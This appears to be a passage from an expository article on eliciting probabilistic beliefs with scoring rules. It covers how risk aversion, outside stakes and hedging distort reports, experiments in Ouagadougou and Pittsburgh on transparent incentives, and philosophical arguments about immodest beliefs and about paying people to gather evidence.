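Suppose a contract pays the forecaster an extra dollar if it rains, whatever she reports. If she were risk-neutral, her best report would still be 0.7, because the dollar doesn't depend on what she reports. If she is risk-averse, the dollar makes an additional cent worth even less to her on rainy days. Replacing S₁(q) with 1 + S₁(q) in her condition lowers her best report from 0.65 to 0.58. The lower report insures her against dry weather, because it pays more if it doesn't rain.

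If the contract instead pays the dollar on dry days, she overstates the chance of rain and reports 0.74. If it pays 40 cents on dry days, she honestly reports 0.7, because that report leaves her with 91 cents whether or not it rains. Armantier and Treich prove that, in general, a risk-averse forecaster reports truthfully at the belief where an honest report would leave her equally well off whether or not the event happens, and shifts her report towards that belief when she holds any other. If her stake is large enough, no such belief exists, and apart from 0 and 1 she either understates every probability or overstates every one.

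Kadane and Winkler called the absence of such outside interests the "no-stake" condition. Some prediction markets violate it by design. Under a market scoring rule, each participant receives the score for her own forecast but pays the previous participant the score for his. She would break even whether or not it rains if she repeated his forecast, so a risk-averse participant shades her forecast towards the previous one rather than towards one half.

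### A bet alongside the forecast

A forecaster can also create a stake for herself. Armantier and Treich let her bet an amount b, up to some limit, that gains kb if the event happens and is lost if it doesn't. She now has two ways of moving money between rainy and dry days. A small increase in her report gains (1 − q) in the rain for every q it loses on dry days, while a small increase in the bet gains k for every 1 it loses. If she bets something but less than the limit, she must be indifferent between the two at the margin, so (1 − q)/q = k and

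q = 1/(1 + k).

Her belief does not appear in the formula. At even odds, with k = 1, she reports 0.5.

Suppose the square-root forecaster has $2 she can bet at even odds. If she believes 0.6, she bets $1.06 and reports 0.5. If she believes 0.7, she bets $1.90 and still reports 0.5. Her report begins to rise only when her belief is above about 0.72, where she has bet all $2. Up to that point, her bet is a better guide to her belief than her report is, though the scoring rule affects the bet too. Armantier and Treich show that when k is above 1, she may bet on an event even though she expects to lose money on the bet, because a low report has left her short of money if the event happens.

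### The experiment in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Burkina Faso in June 2009 with 301 current and former university students. They chose the location partly because the exchange rate let them offer large incentives. Each subject considered 30 events involving a roll of two ten-sided dice, so the experimenters knew each event's true probability. For every event, the subject picked one of 149 rows from a table. Each row stood for a reported probability and listed a payment if the event happened and a payment if it didn't, both calculated from the quadratic rule. The experimenters then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid accordingly.

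In the control group, the rule paid at most 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group was offered payments ten times as large, and the maximum was slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group chose as though those large payments were real but received a flat fee. Two other groups received a bonus if the event happened, 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other. The last two groups could bet any part of 2,000 francs on the event, and a winning bet returned double the amount in one group and four times the amount in the other. Each group had between 41 and 48 subjects.

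Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to the reports in each group. The table shows each curve's value at true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.70, for the events whose probabilities were simplest to work out. It also shows the report that the conditions above predict for someone with square-root utility, a comparison Armantier and Treich did not make.

| Group | Fitted report at 0.25 | Square-root prediction | Fitted report at 0.70 | Square-root prediction |
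|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Tenfold payments | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Hypothetical payments | 0.27 | none | 0.68 | none |
| Small bonus | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Large bonus | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Bet returning double | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Bet returning fourfold | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Larger payments produced much more shading. This fits relative risk aversion that rises with income, and it rules out square-root utility as a full explanation. The hypothetical group's answers were closest to the true probabilities on average, but they were noisier. On the ten simplest events, its members ranked neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 in the control group.

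The bonuses lowered reports of likely events roughly as the theory predicts, but barely changed reports of unlikely ones. Subjects who could bet also reported lower probabilities for likely events while betting heavily on them, as though using the score to insure the bet. They did not follow the theory closely, though, since on average they bet something even on unlikely events and less than everything on likely ones, and their reports did not settle at a single number.

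Risk aversion can't explain all of the shading. The experimenters described each probability as a range of numbers, as a range for the sum of the two dice, and as a pair of ranges with a coin toss to choose between them. A subject who maximizes expected utility and calculates correctly would give the same report for all three descriptions. In the control group, the slope of the fitted curve where it crossed the line of honest reporting was 0.74 for number ranges, but only 0.49 for sums and 0.56 for coin tosses. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat chances that are hard to calculate as if they were unknown, and dislike them for that reason. Subjects may also have misjudged the harder probabilities, in which case some of the apparent misreporting was honest error.

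### Hedging in games

In many experiments, subjects play a game and also earn money for predicting what other players will do. A player who makes a risky move can protect herself by predicting that it will fail.

In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) looked for this in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. If the first player defects, both earn 10 units. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate, which gives both 14, or defect, which gives the second 17 and the first 7. In sessions of ten, each subject chose as second player, then guessed how many of the other nine had cooperated in that role, and finally chose as first player. An exact guess earned 15 units, and the payment fell with the square of the error.

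A subject who planned to cooperate as first player could hedge by guessing low. Suppose she expects six of the others to cooperate. By guessing four, she earns 0.7 units less if six do cooperate but 2.3 units more if only two do, when her own cooperation is likely to bring her a lower payoff.

In the comparison treatment, the experimenters paid for either the game or the guess, chosen at random, and adjusted the exchange rate to keep incentives comparable. If each is equally likely, a subject's expected utility is half that of the game payment plus half that of the guess payment. The guess affects only the second half, so it can't insure the game. If subjects had been hedging under the usual scheme, they should have cooperated more often as first players than subjects in the comparison treatment, or made lower guesses when they cooperated. Blanco and colleagues found neither, and they found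 no hedging when they presented similar payoffs as a financial investment. However, the hedge in the game offered only a couple of units of protection against a possible loss of seven, and subjects performed the task once and had to notice the hedge themselves.

The published version of the study, *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010), reached the more qualified conclusion that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity for it was very prominent. When subjects could easily see the opportunity and had strong incentives to use it, many hedged. Some also expected other players to hedge and chose their best response to that.

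A risk-averse forecaster can gain by misreporting her belief when she also has a stake in the outcome. In one simple game, two players each name heads or tails, and each earns $10 if they match. Each also earns $10 for correctly guessing what the other named. If a player thinks her partner will name heads with probability 0.7, she could name heads and guess heads, which pays $20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. If she names heads and guesses tails, she gets $10 for certain. With square-root utility she prefers the certain $10, so she guesses tails even though she thinks heads is more likely.

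She could also secure the $10 by naming tails and guessing heads. A player who suspects her partner of doing this has reason to think tails more likely than it would be in the game alone, and may then honestly guess tails. Removing that player's own incentive to hedge would not restore the belief she would have held if nobody had been paid for guessing.

### Remedies

Paying for one task at random discourages hedging between tasks if subjects maximize expected utility, but it has no effect on risk aversion within the scoring rule. The square-root forecaster who could bet $2 at even odds would report 0.65 if a coin toss decided whether she received the score or the proceeds of the bet, which is closer than 0.5 to her belief of 0.7 but still too low. Random payment also cannot remove an interest outside the experiment, because a farmer's crop needs rain whichever task the experimenter pays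 for.

Choosing at random which bet counts can also create a different kind of hedge. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, asked subjects to make two bets on the same draw from an urn whose contents they did not know, with a coin toss deciding which bet would count. A subject who bets once on each of two colours that together cover every possible draw has a chance of exactly one half of winning, whatever the urn contains. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can therefore use the coin toss as protection.

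Experimenters can also score a player's prediction against the behavior of someone other than her partner in the game, as Armantier and Treich did in an earlier experiment. Blanco and colleagues observe that this weakens the link between the two payments but that players can still hedge in theory. A player who is unsure how cooperative people are will think a stranger is more likely to be uncooperative if her partner is.

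Paying in chances of a prize removes risk aversion when the forecaster has no other stake. But suppose the prize is a dollar, and she will also receive a dollar from her contract if it rains. With square-root utility, winning the prize adds 1 to her utility on a dry day but only √2 − 1, or 0.41, on a rainy one. Under both the matching mechanism and the binarized quadratic rule, her best report satisfies

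q/(1 − q) = 0.41 × p/(1 − p).

If her belief is 0.7, she reports 0.49, which is further from her belief than the 0.58 she would report with the same stake if the quadratic rule paid her in dollars. Armantier and Treich note that the remedy works in theory only if all payments, including stakes and returns on bets, are also in chances of the prize. They add that experimenters who study an investment decision may not want to remove risk aversion from it. Experimenters have also doubted whether such payments control risk attitudes in practice, and subjects may not understand them.

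An experimenter who knows the forecaster's utility function can adjust the payments instead. A forecaster with square-root utility will report honestly if the experimenter pays her the square of the quadratic score, because her utility is then the quadratic score itself. For a report of 0.7, she receives 83 cents if it rains and 26 cents otherwise, which give her utilities of 0.91 and 0.51.

Theo Offerman, Joep Sonnemans, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker proposed in 2009 that experimenters correct the reports after collecting them. The experimenter first asks subjects about events with known probabilities and records how their reports differ from those probabilities. She then inverts that relationship to convert reports about other events into beliefs. The correction covers both risk aversion and a tendency to treat large chances as smaller than they are, so she doesn't have to separate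 the two.

Armantier and Treich warn that the same person could receive different corrections depending on which known events the experimenter uses for calibration. Under their fitted curves for the Ouagadougou control group, a report of 0.65 converts to 0.70 if the experimenter calibrated with simple ranges, 0.76 with sums of dice and 0.74 with the coin toss. They also consider it unclear how to extend the method to people who have a stake in the outcome or can hedge. They think experimenters who would accept more noise in return for less bias should consider asking for beliefs without paying for accuracy.

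### Why the report alone may not reveal the belief

Suppose an experimenter knows only that a forecaster reported 0.65 under the quadratic rule. For each kind of forecaster, the first-order condition gives the belief that would lead to that report.

| Forecaster | Belief behind a report of 0.65 |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.65 |
| Square-root utility, no stake | 0.70 |
| Square-root utility, gains $1 if it rains | 0.77 |
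| Square-root utility, loses 50 cents if it rains | 0.60 |

Depending on the forecaster's stake in the outcome, the same report could come from any belief strictly between 0 and 1. An experimenter who knows both the forecaster's utility function and the stake can infer the belief. She may need less information to estimate the average belief of a group. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller construct an estimate that requires only the distribution of risk attitudes in the population, though they assume that the score is the forecasters' only interest in the outcome.

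Asking a forecaster again with different payments does not always reveal her belief. For example, a forecaster with exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−x), might believe the probability of rain is 0.7 and stand to gain a dollar if it rains. This stake multiplies her marginal utility in the rain by e^(−1), or 0.37, whatever the scoring rule pays. For every smooth, strictly proper rule and every size of payment, she will give the same report as a forecaster who has the same utility function and no stake but believes the probability is 0.46. We therefore cannot tell the two apart by asking any series of scored questions about rain.

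Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved a more general impossibility result in 1995, which Armantier and Treich summarise. If the experimenter can't observe people's stakes in the outcome, no method that infers their beliefs from how they trade money in one outcome against money in another can guarantee an unbiased answer. This is true even if she knows their utility function and runs several experiments. The stakes can also be non-financial. Blanco and colleagues mention Karni's example of a surgeon who states an operation's chances of success with his reputation in mind.

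Misreporting can also hide a change in belief. A risk-averse forecaster who gains from rain has a reason to understate its chance, but she may also enjoy believing that rain is coming. Suppose she has square-root utility, stands to gain a dollar if it rains, and has let wishful thinking raise her belief from the 0.7 her evidence supports to 0.82. Her best report under the quadratic rule is then 0.70, which matches her evidence even though she has both distorted her belief and misreported it.

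## Does explaining the incentives make reports more truthful?

An experimenter can't tell whether a report of 0.65 is honest without knowing the subject's belief. She can avoid this problem by telling the subject the probability. If the subject knows a computer picks a red urn with a chance of 8 in 10, the honest report is 0.8. Under the binarized rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize, reporting 0.8 also gives the subject the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Subjects who can see how each report affects their chance of winning should therefore be at least as truthful as subjects who can't.

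Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this at the University of Pittsburgh and found that showing subjects the payments made their reports less truthful. Subjects who saw the payments gave a number other than the known probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for subjects who did not see them.

### The urn experiment

The experiment had 299 undergraduates in five groups. In each of ten rounds, a subject saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in 10. She reported that chance on a slider. She then saw two balls drawn from the selected urn, one at a time, and made a new report after each. The prize was $8, and the experimenters paid for one report in each of two rounds. The main results use only the first report of each round because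 it requires no calculation.

Every group heard that the most accurate guess would give the largest chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned.

- In the Information group, the screen showed the chance of winning with each urn as the subject moved the slider. At 0.8, for example, it showed 96% for red and 36% for blue. Subjects also heard a short description of the payment rule, and after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned.
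- The Calculator group had all of this and a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance, for any belief and report the subject entered.
- The No Information group knew only the size of the prize and that accuracy was best. Subjects could ask for the payment rule at the end, and one of the 60 did.
- The Feedback group began with the same instructions as the No Information group, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned.
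- The Description group heard how the rule worked but saw no figures. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the subject wins when her report is above the smaller number, and if it is blue, she wins when her report is below the larger one. This procedure produces exactly the chances of the binarized quadratic rule.

The table gives false reports as a percentage of all first reports in each category.

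| Group | Subjects | All known probabilities | Known probability of 0.5 | Other known probabilities | Of these, towards 0.5 | Of these, towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 60 | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 59 | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No Information | 60 | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 60 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
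| Feedback, last two rounds | 60 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |
| Description | 60 | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

A false report here is any number other than the known probability, which includes slips and disbelief as well as deliberate misreporting. But few of the errors were tiny. The average false report in the Information group was off by 17 percentage points, and when the known probability was not one half, 40.6% of that group's reports were off by more than five points.

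*Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported error rates above 40% under transparent incentives and said that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The published version keeps both figures. The 15% are the Information subjects who reported the known probability in all ten rounds. Half of the No Information group did so. The No Information error rate changed slightly, from 20.6% in the earlier version to 21.7% in the published one.

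Within the Information group, the evidence that errors leaned towards one half is only moderately strong (p = 0.058). The evidence is much clearer between groups, where showing the payments raised the share of reports with errors towards one half from 5.8% to 28.3%. The share with errors towards the nearer extreme rose less, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

The Feedback group fits this account less well. Its errors increased as subjects learned what their reports had earned, but most of the increase was in errors towards 0 or 1. Danz and colleagues describe this as growing centre bias, though in the working paper they wrote that they detected no pull to the centre in this group at any point. The form of the feedback may explain the difference. Subjects saw only their chance of winning for the urn the computer had selected, which was usually the likelier one. If a subject reports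 0.8 for the red urn, then learns that red was selected and that she had a 96% chance of winning, she may reason that a report of 1 would have given her 100%.

Later in each round, subjects had to update their reports on the balls they had seen, and these reports showed a similar pattern to the first. Since few people can do that calculation exactly, Danz and colleagues counted reports that missed the correct answer by more than 15 points. These made up 33% of the Information group's later reports and between 25% and 28% of those in most other groups. When the correct answer was some distance from both one half and certainty, the Information group answered exactly one half 11.6% of the time, four times as often as the No Information group.

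### Choosing among the payments directly

Danz and colleagues argue that a mechanism should reward honesty in practice as well as in theory, a property they call behavioural incentive compatibility. They propose two conditions. Information about the incentives should make truthful reports more common, and most people who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is theoretically best for them. Both conditions are weak, since a mechanism could meet them even if many people misreported.

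The urn experiment shows that the binarized rule fails the condition about information. To test the condition about direct choice, the researchers had 162 other subjects choose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red ticket and a blue ticket, without asking them for a probability. One pair offered a 100% chance of $8 on red and nothing on blue, the next offered 99% and 19%, and so on through the payments of the binarized rule. Subjects knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other.

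When red had a 20% chance, the best pair won 84% of the time overall, and the pair with equal tickets won 75%. Yet 50.6% of subjects chose a pair more even than the best one, and 19.8% chose a less even one, so at most 30% chose the best. When red had a 30% chance, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%, so at most 43% chose the best. These choices were more scattered than the reports in the urn experiment, perhaps because nobody had told these subjects that any choice was best. The choices show that the payments attract people towards the middle even when there is no belief to report.

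### Confusion, indifference or caution

A subject who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. In the working paper, Danz and colleagues calculated that truthful first reports would have earned $6.27 on average. The Information group's actual reports were worth $6.11, and a subject who always reported 0.5 could have expected $6.00. With so little money at stake, a subject might reasonably not bother to find the best report.

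Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the quadratic formula, a misreport of a given size costs the same at every belief, so indifference alone should produce as many extra errors when the known probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.8. But showing the payments hardly changed the error rate at 0.5, which was 24.6% with information and 23.7% without. Something about the payments themselves must have led subjects with other beliefs to misreport, and the low cost of misreporting made this easy.

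One possible explanation is that subjects combine the two chances on the screen incorrectly. A subject who knows that red has a chance of 0.8 should give the red figure four times the weight of the blue one. If she weights them equally, a report of 0.8 seems to win 66% of the time and a report of 0.5 seems to win 75%, so she reports 0.5. One subject wrote afterwards that sticking to a 75% chance with either urn seemed the way to earn the most, which was false for known probabilities other than one half.

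Another subject could calculate correctly and still prefer a report closer to 50–50. Suppose she dislikes the gap between her chances of winning in the likely and unlikely cases, and will give up one point of overall chance to narrow it by ten. Moving her report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers her overall chance by one point and narrows the gap from 60 to 40, so she prefers 0.7. Moving on to 0.6 would narrow the gap by another 20 but lower her overall chance by three more points, which is more than she will give up. She therefore deliberately reports 0.7, accepting a lower chance in the likely case to get a higher one in the unlikely case. An expected-utility maximizer would never do this when there is only one prize, however much she disliked risk. The subject who called themselves "pretty risk adverse" and settled on 50–50 may have had a preference like this.

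These two subjects can't be told apart by their reports. Danz and colleagues found a stronger pull towards the middle at 0.2 and 0.8 than at 0.3 and 0.7. They note that this is consistent with hedging, because the more extreme the starting belief, the more a step towards the middle raises the worse chance relative to how much it lowers the better one. But the same trade would also look attractive to someone who had the weights wrong.

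The calculator gives better evidence, because it should correct a subject who averages but make no difference to one who dislikes the gap. It reduced errors towards one half from 28.3% to 16.9%, so misunderstanding caused some of these errors. Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between groups that 38% of the Information group's errors at probabilities other than one half came from the task itself, about 25% from failure to combine the chances, and the remaining 37% from some other feature of the payments. The 25% is rough because it rests on a difference between groups with a p-value of 0.056, and it would be too low if some subjects ignored the calculator or couldn't follow it. Subjects who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made fewer errors in the Calculator group, but not in the Information group.

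Deliberate hedging could account for little more than half of the remaining 37%, judging by the direction of the errors. The Calculator group still made 19.5 points more errors at these probabilities than the No Information group, but only 11.1 of those points were towards one half. A subject who wanted more even chances would have no reason to move the other way.

Subjects' answers to other questions also suggest that much of the misreporting was not a considered strategy. In the Information group, 70% agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess, although only 15% had reported the known probability every time. Some may not have wanted to admit misreporting, but others probably didn't think their reports were false. Risk aversion, measured by a separate choice between a gamble and a sure sum, did not predict who misreported in any group, but that choice may not capture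 a dislike of uneven chances.

### Tests with other subjects and other rules

The same team also studied people's beliefs about their own performance, which an experimenter can't supply. They repeated a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund online with 147 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students added numbers for pay, chose whether to compete in a tournament, and estimated how they ranked in a group of four. Among those who did not see the payments for accurate estimates, men put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the payments, the gap was 4 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

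The original study used confidence to explain part of the gap between men and women in willingness to compete. In the group without payment information, controlling for confidence reduces the gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15, which supports that explanation. In the group with payment information, the gap goes from 36 points to 38. A researcher with only the second set of data would conclude that confidence explained none of the gap. Danz and colleagues reviewed earlier papers that used the binarized rule and found that about 70% had given subjects some figures for the payments.

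They also ran the urn task online under the ordinary quadratic rule, with 60 subjects in each group. False reports were again more common with information (39.2%) than without it (25.6%), chiefly at probabilities other than one half. Risk aversion could produce this result because this rule pays in money, but measured risk attitudes again did not predict who misreported.

In the conference slides *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Christina Che Sun (2022) reported that revealing the incentives of the matching-probabilities mechanism also increased false reports. She attributed this to misunderstanding. Subjects spent the same amount of time on the task whether or not they received this information, which counts against the idea that it made them careless.

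Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty. There is still little independent evidence for this. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original Pittsburgh data, confirmed the centre bias and found that it survived further statistical checks. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it does not show that other subjects would behave the same way.

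Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to collect new data by asking 140 people at a conference about the odds in the UK National Lottery, with and without an explanation of the binarized rule. The attempt failed because only eight people took part.

It is unclear whether experimenters need to pay for beliefs at all. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, asked people to report probabilities that the researchers had given them, using the binarized rule, the matching mechanism or unpaid questions. Both paid methods took more time and effort than the unpaid questions. The binarized rule also led to systematically larger errors, and the matching mechanism reduced accuracy by a smaller amount.

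People with better probabilistic reasoning made smaller errors under the matching mechanism but not under the binarized rule. According to a summary on the blog of the research centre that published the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found the matching mechanism harder often put in more effort, which improved their accuracy. Nothing similar happened with the binarized rule. If misunderstanding causes the errors, skill and effort seem able to overcome it only under the matching mechanism.

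### The case for paying

Defenders of paid elicitation can cite earlier comparisons that favoured it. In *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) used five paid methods and one unpaid method to elicit people's beliefs in a simple two-player game. The paid methods did equally well, and the beliefs they elicited predicted the subjects' own later actions better than unpaid answers did. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found that Hossain and Okui's results favouring the binarized rule over the quadratic rule still held when different subjects faced each rule.

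These findings can be reconciled with the Pittsburgh experiment. A rule can outperform the ordinary quadratic rule and still do worse when subjects see its payments than when they don't. The No Information group was also working for the $8 prize and had heard that accuracy would help them win it, so the experiment isolates the effect of showing the figures and provides little evidence about the effect of paying. The comparison by Banko-Ferran and colleagues does include unpaid answers, but participants only had to repeat probabilities. Payment is more likely to help when people must work out what they believe, as when predicting another player.

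One response is to pay for accuracy without showing subjects the payment figures. The Description group made few errors, even though subjects good at math could have calculated every payment from what they were told. Danz and colleagues doubt that many did, and they are uneasy about recommending a rule that works best when subjects don't understand it. Its success would then depend on subjects trusting the experimenter's claim that honesty pays, or having no reason to report anything but their beliefs.

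Other researchers have tried to make the best choice easier to see, as Healy did with his list of choices between a bet and a lottery. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief Elicitation in the Presence of Naïve Respondents*, compared two versions of the matching mechanism, one in which subjects declared a number and one run like an auction with a rising clock. The clock version produced more accurate beliefs, and more subjects followed the best strategy.

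Danz and colleagues suggest asking subjects for less than an exact probability. If a researcher only needs to know whether a subject thinks an event has more than a 30% chance, she can offer a choice between a ticket that wins with a 70% chance if the event happens and a ticket that wins with a 30% chance if it doesn't. A subject who believes 0.35 wins 24.5% of the time with the first ticket and 19.5% with the second, so choosing the wrong ticket lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points. Under the binarized quadratic rule, reporting 0.25 instead of 0.35 lowers it by only one point. The loss from choosing the wrong ticket equals the distance between the belief and the cutoff, while the loss under the scoring rule equals the square of the misreport. The simpler question gives a stronger incentive, but the researcher learns only which side of 30% the belief is on.

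## Would an agent knowingly change its own belief to be paid more?

Suppose the forecaster who believes 0.7 can take a pill that will make her believe 0.9. The weather service pays her through the matching-probabilities mechanism, she knows what the pill does, and she cares only about her chance of winning the prize. If she believed 0.9, she would estimate her chance of winning at 0.905 instead of 0.745.

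But she has to decide whether to take the pill while she still believes 0.7. Based on that belief, taking it would lower her chance by 0.02. She would arrive at the higher figure only after the pill had changed her belief.

The same conclusion follows without arithmetic. The weather service pays the forecaster for her report and can't see her belief, so she would earn as much by still believing 0.7 and reporting 0.9 as by changing her belief to 0.9 and reporting that. Under a proper rule, lying can't raise her expected payment, so changing her belief can't either. This holds as long as her belief affects her payment only through her report.

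If someone slipped her the pill anyway, she would then refuse an antidote. With a belief of 0.9, she would expect going back to 0.7 to lower her payment from 0.905 to 0.885.

### Immodest beliefs

Philosophers call a belief immodest if the person who holds it expects it to be at least as accurate as any alternative. The word comes from David Lewis's 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*, which applied it to systematic ways of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. Lewis pointed out that anyone choosing the most accurate method already needs a method to estimate accuracy. He compared this to choosing a consumer magazine from rankings that consumer magazines publish. A reader can't keep fully trusting a magazine that recommends a rival over itself.

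Passing this test doesn't show that a belief is reasonable. Lewis retells a story about a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable, and he concludes that a method worth trusting must be immodest, but that immodesty is not enough. The forecaster's belief is immodest at 0.7 and just as immodest at 0.9 after the pill, although her evidence supports only 0.7. The argument against the pill therefore gives her a reason to keep her current belief whether or not that belief is reasonable.

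Under an improper rule, an agent may want to change her belief. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce considers penalties equal to the distance between a belief and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) raised to some power. Only the square is strictly proper. If the power is 3, an agent who believes the event has probability 0.7 expects the smallest penalty from believing 0.604 instead. Once she believes 0.604, she prefers 0.553, then 0.526, and so on towards one half. If the power is 1.5, she moves from 0.7 to 0.845, then to 0.967, then to 0.999. Lewis had this kind of repeated switching in mind when he called immodesty a condition for stable trust. Someone who cares about accuracy and trusts her own estimates must keep switching until she reaches a belief she does not expect to improve on.

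If the penalty is the plain distance between her belief and the truth, the agent goes straight to certainty. In Joyce's example, a person knows that a die is fair, and so believes of each face, with probability 5/6, that it won't come up. Exactly one of these six claims is false, so the person's distances add up to 1.67. Someone certain of all six claims, which can't all be true, has a total of only 1. Squaring the distances reverses the order, giving the first person 0.83 and the second 1.

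Joyce uses examples like this to argue that a good measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. If a person's beliefs are modest, they give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce likens her to someone who thinks "it is raining, but I don't believe it is". But for any set of probabilities, a person could know that these are the objective chances and know nothing else relevant, and she would then be right to adopt them. If a measure made her expect other beliefs to be more accurate, it would wrongly imply that her beliefs were irrational. Joyce acknowledges that some philosophers reject the premise that rational beliefs can't be modest.

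Allan Gibbard argued in 2008 that a concern for truth does not by itself make people immodest. Someone who wants to minimize the absolute distance between her beliefs and the truth seems to care about truth too, yet if she believes something to degree 0.7, she would rather be certain of it. Gibbard traced immodesty to the use of beliefs in guiding action. A person who must decide whether to plant, travel or bet expects to choose best if she is guided by the probabilities she now holds. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* develops this connection with a theorem of Mark Schervish. A practically rational agent will measure the expected loss from her belief by a strictly proper rule, and the decisions she expects to face determine which one. The matching mechanism applies the same idea on a small scale, since it picks one choice at random from a long list and uses her report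 to make it.

This account explains why the forecaster refuses the pill even if she cares only about the prize.

### Why learning is different

Now suppose the forecaster believes 0.5 and can look at a satellite picture. She expects it to move her belief to 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The table gives her chance of winning under the matching mechanism, calculated from her belief after seeing the picture.

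| Belief after looking | If she still reports 0.5 | If she reports her new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.520 |
| 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.670 |

Before looking at the picture, she expects a 0.625 chance of winning if she ignores it and a 0.67 chance if she uses it, so by her current belief using it raises her chance by 0.045. A pill that raised her belief from 0.5 to 0.8 would also leave her thinking she had a 0.82 chance of winning, but by her current belief it would lower her chance to 0.58.

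The picture differs from the pill because it is more likely to show rain clouds when rain is coming. She also can't choose which way it will move her belief. The average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, the belief she started with, and for an agent who updates correctly, the average always equals the starting belief. If she expected the picture to make rain seem more likely on average, she should already think rain more likely.

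The expected-score function G is convex, so the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8 is at least its value at 0.5, and is greater if the rule is strictly proper. Free evidence that might change her belief therefore raises the score she expects under any strictly proper rule the weather service uses. Under the matching mechanism, the gain is half the average squared change in her belief.

She may still be disappointed. If the picture shows clear skies, her expected chance of winning falls from 0.625 to 0.52. But she has no reason to wish she could forget the picture, because by her new belief, reporting 0.5 again would lower her chance further, to 0.475.

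### Paying people to look things up

Gathering evidence usually takes time or money, so the payment rule affects how much of it people gather. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who must state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. She starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. After she sees k heads in n flips, her probability that the next flip will land heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

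Suppose the quadratic rule pays her up to a dollar. Her first flip moves her belief from one half to one third or two thirds, and raises her expected payment by 2.8 cents. A second flip would add 1.4 cents. If each flip costs two cents, she flips only once.

Neyman and colleagues show that another coin flip raises the expected reward under every strictly proper rule, but the size of the increase depends on the rule and the earlier flips. To compare the rules, they rescale each one so that a forecaster who never flips expects 0 and one who knows the coin's bias expects 1 on average. On that scale, the first flip is worth 0.33 under the quadratic rule and 0.29 under the logarithmic rule. But if the first five flips all land heads, the sixth is worth 0.023 under the quadratic rule and 0.035 under the logarithmic rule, which gives a larger reward for extra precision near certainty. They also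 derive an index that ranks the rules by how much error remains when flips cost little, and they identify the one rule that scores best.

A weather service wants its forecasters to look at satellite pictures, but an experimenter studying what people already believe doesn't want them to look, and she may unintentionally pay them to do it. With an $8 prize, the picture in the table is worth 36 cents to the forecaster. If looking takes effort that she values at less than 36 cents, she will look and honestly report 0.2 or 0.8, and the experimenter will never learn that the forecaster's belief was 0.5 when she was asked.

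*Robust scoring rules* (Tsakas 2020) gives the example of a political campaign that surveys voters about whether a proposed project will succeed. The campaign wants to know what the electorate believes. If the payment leads respondents to read up on the project, their answers no longer represent the voters outside the sample, who had no reason to do so. The same problem arises when researchers use a subject's stated belief to explain a choice she made without reading up on the relevant facts.

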